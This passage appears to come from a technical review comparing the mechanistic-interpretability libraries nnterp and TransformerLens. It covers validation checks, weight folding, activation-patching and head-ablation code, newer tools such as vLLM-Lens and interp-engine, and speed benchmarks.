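The check can also fail when the hook is right. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have learned attention sinks, which take a share of each head's attention without belonging to any token, so the weights on the tokens sum to less than 1. Dumas lists gpt-oss among the models whose attention support is unfinished, though the paper doesn't give the reason.

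### How many models work

The paper's figures for coverage don't agree. Dumas gives more than 50 model variants from 16 architecture families in the abstract, 21 families in the section on validation, and 26 successfully tested model classes in the appendix. Some of the difference may come from what Dumas counts as a family, which the paper doesn't define. BLOOM and Gemma 3, for example, each appear in the appendix list with two classes.

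The list of classes is the most useful of these, because a researcher can look up the class named in a model's Hugging Face configuration file. However, some accessors don't work for every class on the list. Four of the 26 classes (DBRX, gpt-oss, Qwen2-MoE and StableLM) don't yet have finished support for attention probabilities, and `mlps_output` isn't available for OPT. Dumas doesn't report which checks each class passed, or with which library versions.

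### Errors that would pass every check

In the paper, Dumas describes the tests as "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees" and warns that subtle bugs may remain. In the README for version 1.3.0, *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers*, Dumas promises "perfect compatibility" with the Hugging Face implementations, but the documentation explicitly disclaims that guarantee. The paper's description fits the tests better.

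Most of the checks test tensor shapes, and many tensors in a transformer have the same shape. Suppose a researcher adds a new architecture and enters the name of the normalization before the MLP as `mlp_name`. `mlps_output[5]` then returns the MLP's input. This tensor passes the checks because it has the expected shape and changing it affects the logits. The skipping test also passes, because it deals only with whole layers. The model would load without an error, but every measurement of the MLPs' contributions would be wrong.

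A numerical comparison with the original model would catch errors like this, but neither the paper nor the documentation describes one. (Some machine-written summaries of the paper state that it includes one.) The logits of an unmodified run ought to match anyway, because the original code does the computing. The accessors could still be wrong, because they depend on nnterp having found the right place in the model.

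Researchers can do the comparison themselves in a few lines:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

prompt = "The capital of Italy is"
original = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2").to(model.device)
tokens = model.tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)

with torch.no_grad():
    expected = original(**tokens, output_hidden_states=True)

with model.trace(prompt):
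    layer_5 = model.layers_output[5].save()
    logits = model.logits.save()

print((layer_5 - expected.hidden_states[6]).abs().max())
print((logits - expected.logits).abs().max())
```

Both differences should be zero or very small. Hugging Face's list of hidden states begins with the embeddings, so layer 5 corresponds to entry 6. The last entry doesn't match the last layer's raw output because it has already gone through the final normalization. To check the attention and MLP accessors, a researcher can attach a PyTorch hook to the module in the original model and compare its output in the same way. If `enable_attention_probs` is on, the original should also use eager attention, because the faster implementations round slightly differently.

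### Newer versions of NNsight and transformers

It is unclear whether nnterp 1.3.0 works with the current versions of NNsight and transformers, the two libraries it depends on. Version 1.3.0 was still the newest release in late October 2026, but its README doesn't mention a test with NNsight 0.8 or transformers 5, and the documentation doesn't name any tested pair of versions. Both libraries are still being updated. PyPI verified the files of NNsight 0.8.4 on 23 November 2026. Hugging Face released transformers 5.21.0 on 26 October and both 5.21.1 and 5.22.0 three days later, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Version 5.21.1 fixed a change that had stopped vLLM from loading some models, so such updates can break other libraries as well as nnterp.

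Attention probabilities are the part most likely to fail. Version 5 of Transformers standardizes components such as attention across models and introduces a common interface for different attention implementations (InfoQ, 2025). This could eventually help nnterp, since one hook might then work for many architectures. But any path that refers to the old code may need rewriting in the short run, and a later change to the shared code could break many models at once.

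NNsight's `source` feature can break if the test cache isn't cleared, so Dumas tells developers to clear it before each run, and to delete Python's cached files as well if that isn't enough.

For a new project, the safest approach is to run `run_tests` on the relevant model classes right after installation and then pin the versions of all three libraries in a requirements file. NVIDIA's developers did the same for their Llama example when they repaired it. If a test fails, Dumas asks users to try the equivalent code in plain NNsight and check that the model loads with transformers alone before reporting a bug in nnterp.

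## How nnterp compares with TransformerLens

Since version 3.0, released in April 2026, TransformerLens can run Hugging Face's own model code, as nnterp does. Dumas's comparison from November 2025 therefore applies only to versions 1 and 2. The libraries still differ in how much of a layer's internals their common names cover, and in the kind of code a researcher writes.

### One implementation with hooks everywhere

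Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team because he was frustrated with the open-source tools for looking inside models. An advantage of its original design is that someone who writes a model for research can put an access point at any step of the computation.

HookedTransformer does this with small modules called HookPoints. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a HookPoint passes its input through unchanged unless the researcher attaches a function that reads or replaces it. Each HookPoint has a fixed name. In both GPT-2 and Llama, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is the residual stream after layer 5, and `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` holds that layer's queries, already split by attention head. For one prompt of five tokens in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 heads per layer and 64 numbers per head, the queries have the shape 1 × 5 × 12 × 64.

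TransformerLens also gives the weights a common layout. `W_Q`, the matrix that produces the queries, always has the shape heads × width × numbers per head. A researcher can therefore write one weights-only analysis for all model families, such as a test of whether one head's output feeds into another head's queries. In nnterp, the same analysis needs a separate case for each family.

### Weight processing

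HookedTransformer also rewrites a model's weights when it loads them. The rewritten model gives the same next-token probabilities apart from rounding, but its parts are easier to study separately. *Further Comments*, in TransformerLens's documentation, derives each step of the rewrite.

The step called `fold_ln` simplifies the normalization. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which does four things to a vector `x`:

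```
x1 = x - mean(x)
x2 = x1 / sqrt(mean(x1²))
x3 = x2 * w
x4 = x3 + b
```

Here `w` and `b` are learned. The next module multiplies `x4` by a matrix `W` and adds a bias `B`. Since the last two steps of LayerNorm are linear, TransformerLens can merge them into that module:

```
W_eff = diag(w) · W
B_eff = B + b · W
```

The normalization then only centers and rescales the vector. Doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, so the rescaling isn't linear and has to stay.

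`center_writing_weights` relies on the first line of LayerNorm. Every module that reads from the residual stream first subtracts the vector's mean, so the mean never affects the result. TransformerLens removes it from the weights that write to the stream. (Llama's normalization doesn't subtract the mean, so this argument doesn't apply there.)

Some models add a constant to every value in an attention block. A head's attention probabilities sum to 1, so the constant passes through the weighted average unchanged, whatever the head attends to. TransformerLens's `fold_value_biases` moves it to the bias of the whole block, so that researchers don't mistake it for something a particular head computed.

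The last step, `center_unembed`, changes the output head's matrix, also called the unembedding. TransformerLens subtracts the mean from each of its rows. Take a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and suppose the final vector is (1, 1):

```
original rows:   (3,  0,  0)   (0, 2, 1)
centered rows:   (2, -1, -1)   (-1, 1, 0)
```

Adding the two rows gives the logits:

| Token | Original logit | Centered logit | Probability in both cases |
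|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 3 | 1 | 0.665 |
| Milan | 2 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Paris | 1 | -1 | 0.090 |

Centering lowers every logit by 2. The softmax divides each token's exponential by the sum of all three, so the common factor e² cancels and the probabilities stay the same.

The size of the shift depends on the final vector, which matters when a researcher reports a single logit. If an intervention changes the vector to (2, 1), the original logit for Rome rises from 3 to 6, while the centered logit rises only from 1 to 3. The gap between the Rome and Milan logits grows from 1 to 4 in both versions. Differences between logits are therefore safer to compare across the two libraries than single logits.

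Much existing research code, such as code for direct logit attribution, assumes processed weights. Direct logit attribution splits a logit into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs by multiplying each one's output by the unembedding. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights give wrong attributions for this kind of analysis. The same page recommends processed weights for the logit lens, but nnterp's `logit_lens` doesn't need them because it applies the complete final normalization, including `w` and `b`, before the output head.

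Stored activations can also differ between the two libraries. In GPT-2, a residual-stream vector from HookedTransformer is the nnterp vector with its mean subtracted. LayerNorm removes this difference, but a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) usually doesn't, so it may score the two vectors differently.

### What the design cost

TransformerLens's maintainers have since described the same two problems as Dumas: manual work for each architecture and mismatches with the original model. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls adding new models the "single biggest pain point" of the first two versions and describes any divergence from Hugging Face as a latent source of bugs. At the release of version 2.0, the library supported about two dozen model families, and the backlog of requests for others was growing.

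The mismatch is usually small. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, had logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 when run in half precision. An error that size changes a token's probability by roughly 0.2% of its value. Mixtral is an unfavorable case because each layer sends a token to only a few of its subnetworks, and a tiny rounding error can change which ones are used. Skipping the weight processing reduces the error.

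### TransformerLens 3.0

Jonah Larson, a software engineer who became the primary maintainer of TransformerLens in February 2026, released version 3.0 on 17 April. Its new class, TransformerBridge, keeps the Hugging Face model and adds hooks through an adapter. The adapter specifies where an architecture's embedding, attention, MLP and normalization components are, so contributors write one adapter per architecture instead of a new model. At release, adapters for 48 architectures covered about 9,000 models. The architectures include Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and LLaVA, which also processes images. According to its README, TransformerLens now supports more than 50 architecture families.

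TransformerLens's figure of 9,000 isn't comparable with nnterp's 50 or so model variants. Dumas counts models that nnterp has run successfully in tests. The TransformerLens figure includes every listed model that an adapter should fit, and the project records separately which of them someone has verified.

TransformerBridge leaves the weights unchanged when it loads a model. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` afterward applies the old processing to the weights in place, so researchers have to reload the model to get the raw weights back. With `no_processing=True`, the same call provides the old hook names and shapes without changing the weights, which is useful for moving an older script to the new class.

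HookedTransformer still works in TransformerLens 3, but the maintainers have deprecated it and plan to remove it in the next major version. According to the migration guide, most scripts need little more than a new import and a new line for loading the model.

The three classes now compare as follows:

| | nnterp's StandardizedTransformer | HookedTransformer | TransformerBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
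| Model code | Hugging Face | TransformerLens | Hugging Face, with added hooks |
| Depth of standard names | Layers, attention and MLP blocks; attention probabilities for many models | Also queries, keys and values per head, and MLP neurons | Much the same as HookedTransformer, with exceptions for some architectures |
| Weights after loading | Unchanged | Folded and centered | Unchanged unless the user asks for processing |
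| Work for a new architecture | None, or a `RenameConfig` | A new implementation | An adapter |
| Style of code | Traces | Hooks and caches | Hooks and caches |
| Where the model runs | Own hardware or NDIF | Own hardware | Own hardware |

nnterp's documentation still gives the use of Hugging Face's code as the main difference between the libraries, which is now out of date.

### The same experiment in both libraries

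Activation patching is a common way to find out where a model stores a piece of information. The researcher takes an activation from one prompt and inserts it into a run on another. If the model then answers as it would for the first prompt, the activation carried the relevant information. This version copies the last token's vector after layer 5 from a prompt about Italy to one about France. In nnterp:

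```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

model = StandardizedTransformer("openai-community/gpt2")

with model.trace("The capital of Italy is"):
    italy = model.layers_output[5][:, -1].save()

with model.trace("The capital of France is"):
    model.layers_output[5][:, -1] = italy
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

In TransformerLens 3:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

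bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")

_, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("The capital of Italy is")
italy = cache["blocks.5.hook_out"][:, -1]

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, -1] = italy
    return activation

logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    "The capital of France is",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_out", patch)],
)
```

With HookedTransformer, the loading line would be `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")` and the hook's name `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`. Everything else would stay the same.

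The nnterp version is shorter, and the code for the change appears at the point in the run where the change happens. Its lines must follow the model's order of computation, whereas TransformerLens finds each hook by name, so users can list hooks for different layers in any order. TransformerLens's `run_with_cache` is convenient for exploring because it stores nearly every activation, but this can take a lot of memory. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, GPT-2's attention probabilities alone take up 576 megabytes in 32-bit precision (12 layers × 12 heads × 1,000 × 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes). The `names_filter` argument limits the cache to chosen activations.

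The two scripts won't give identical logits because TransformerLens, by default, puts a beginning-of-text token in front of every prompt. It does this even for models that weren't trained with one, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. nnterp follows the model's own tokenizer, and GPT-2's adds no such token, so position 0 is "The" in nnterp and the extra token in TransformerLens. Both scripts count positions from the end, which avoids patching the wrong word. A researcher can get matching logits by preparing the input with `bridge.to_tokens(prompt, prepend_bos=False)`.

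With nnterp's `skip_layers`, an experiment can start in the middle of the model, which saves time when a researcher tests many changes to later layers. TransformerBridge can stop a run early but can't start one partway through the model. According to the TransformerLens API reference, this is because Hugging Face's code controls the loop over the layers, and the maintainers considered the possible workarounds too fragile.

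### Access to individual heads

The difference in depth shows up as soon as an experiment concerns a single head. Setting the output of head 3 in layer 5 to zero looks like this in TransformerLens:

```python
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)

def remove_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return z

logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    "The capital of Italy is",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", remove_head)],
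)
```

nnterp has no accessor for this. The researcher needs to know that GPT-2 joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, that head 3 occupies numbers 192 to 255, and that the module which receives this vector is called `c_proj`:

```python
with model.trace("The capital of Italy is"):
    model.layers[5].self_attn.c_proj.input[:, :, 192:256] = 0
    logits = model.logits.save()
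```

On Llama 2 7B, the module is `o_proj` and each head has 128 numbers, so both the name and the slice have to change. The TransformerLens version needs no changes. This is a strong reason to prefer TransformerLens for research on circuits, which often depends on identifying what each head does.

TransformerBridge's uniform names have gaps too. For the DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1 models, which compress their keys and values, it doesn't offer the usual separate access points for the inputs to queries, keys and values. TransformerLens' documentation page *TransformerBridge Model Structure* also lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` both as the attention block's output and as the residual stream after attention, which are different tensors. A researcher who relies on this hook should check which one it returns.

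### Adding and checking a model

Adding a new architecture takes less work in nnterp than in TransformerBridge. An nnterp user writes at most a short `RenameConfig`, while a TransformerBridge adapter must also describe the inside of the attention block and pass the project's review. Larson is working on a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft adapters from the name of a Hugging Face architecture.

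TransformerBridge is tested more strictly than nnterp. Its verification suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the underlying Hugging Face model, and the results appear in a public compatibility table. The suite doesn't yet cover Mamba, which has its own tests. nnterp's load-time checks include no documented comparison of this kind.

TransformerBridge also needs a logit comparison more than nnterp does. For models like GPT-2, which compute queries, keys and values with a single matrix, the bridge itself turns the attention scores into probabilities so that researchers can hook them. Some of the attention calculation therefore seems to run in TransformerLens's code, and a mistake there could change the logits. An unmodified nnterp run doesn't have this risk. In either library, though, comparing logits wouldn't reveal a name that points to the wrong tensor.

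### Speed

Dumas didn't measure nnterp's speed. The paper refers to tests of NNsight and argues that a thin wrapper inherits its performance. In those tests, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues loaded three models on a machine with four H100 graphics cards and ran activation patching on one batch of 32 sentences. These are the average times in seconds:

| Model | Loading, NNsight | Loading, TransformerLens | Patching, NNsight | Patching, TransformerLens |
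|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 3.5 | 9.0 | 0.073 | 0.205 |
| Gemma 7B | 6.4 | 21.6 | 0.227 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 20.6 | 0.335 | 0.332 |

TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model, probably because it had to convert the weights. Patching was much slower on GPT2-XL, slightly faster on Gemma and equally fast on Llama. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues concluded that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library mainly for its features and usability.

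Dumas adds that NNsight uses less memory, but this comparison has no memory figures. *TDHook* (2025), which introduces a competing library and benchmarks it against several others, provides some support. In those tests, TransformerLens needed extra memory to convert a model during setup, and the problem grew with model size.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. They all concern HookedTransformer, whereas TransformerBridge doesn't convert the weights by default, so it should load faster and need less memory. NNsight has also replaced its engine since the test.

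A newer test compared TransformerLens and Hugging Face's code with vLLM-Lens, a tool that reads and steers the residual stream inside vLLM, the fast engine for running language models. Its developers generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B while recording one layer's activations. In *vLLM-Lens*, they report that their tool was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's code and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, whose version they don't specify. They mention nnterp among the slower tools based on Hugging Face but didn't time it. They had tuned vLLM-Lens on the same cluster, which they acknowledge may favor it. Anyone who needs activations from thousands of long answers will probably still gain more from a different engine than from choosing between nnterp and TransformerLens.

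### interp-engine

Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the internals of language models, released interp-engine on 31 August 2026. Lin (2026) describes it in *Introducing* as the software behind the platform's own tools, including steering and circuit tracing. It runs on vLLM by default and offers 34 standard hook points across models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. According to Lin, standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream.

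Lin reports that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's code on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration with the same model, it finished about seven times as fast and produced the same outputs. The larger figure probably reflects many requests running at once, when vLLM gains the most speed. The tool's maker reported both figures.

Unlike nnterp and TransformerBridge, this design doesn't run Hugging Face's model code. It uses vLLM's own optimized versions of the models, so researchers study code that differs from the Hugging Face release, as they did with HookedTransformer. To guard against errors, Neuronpedia has compared the outputs of more than 50 models with those from Hugging Face's code and other interpretability engines, and it publishes the scripts so that others can repeat the comparison. Lin says these checks also uncovered wrong outputs in several other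 engines, but doesn't name those engines.
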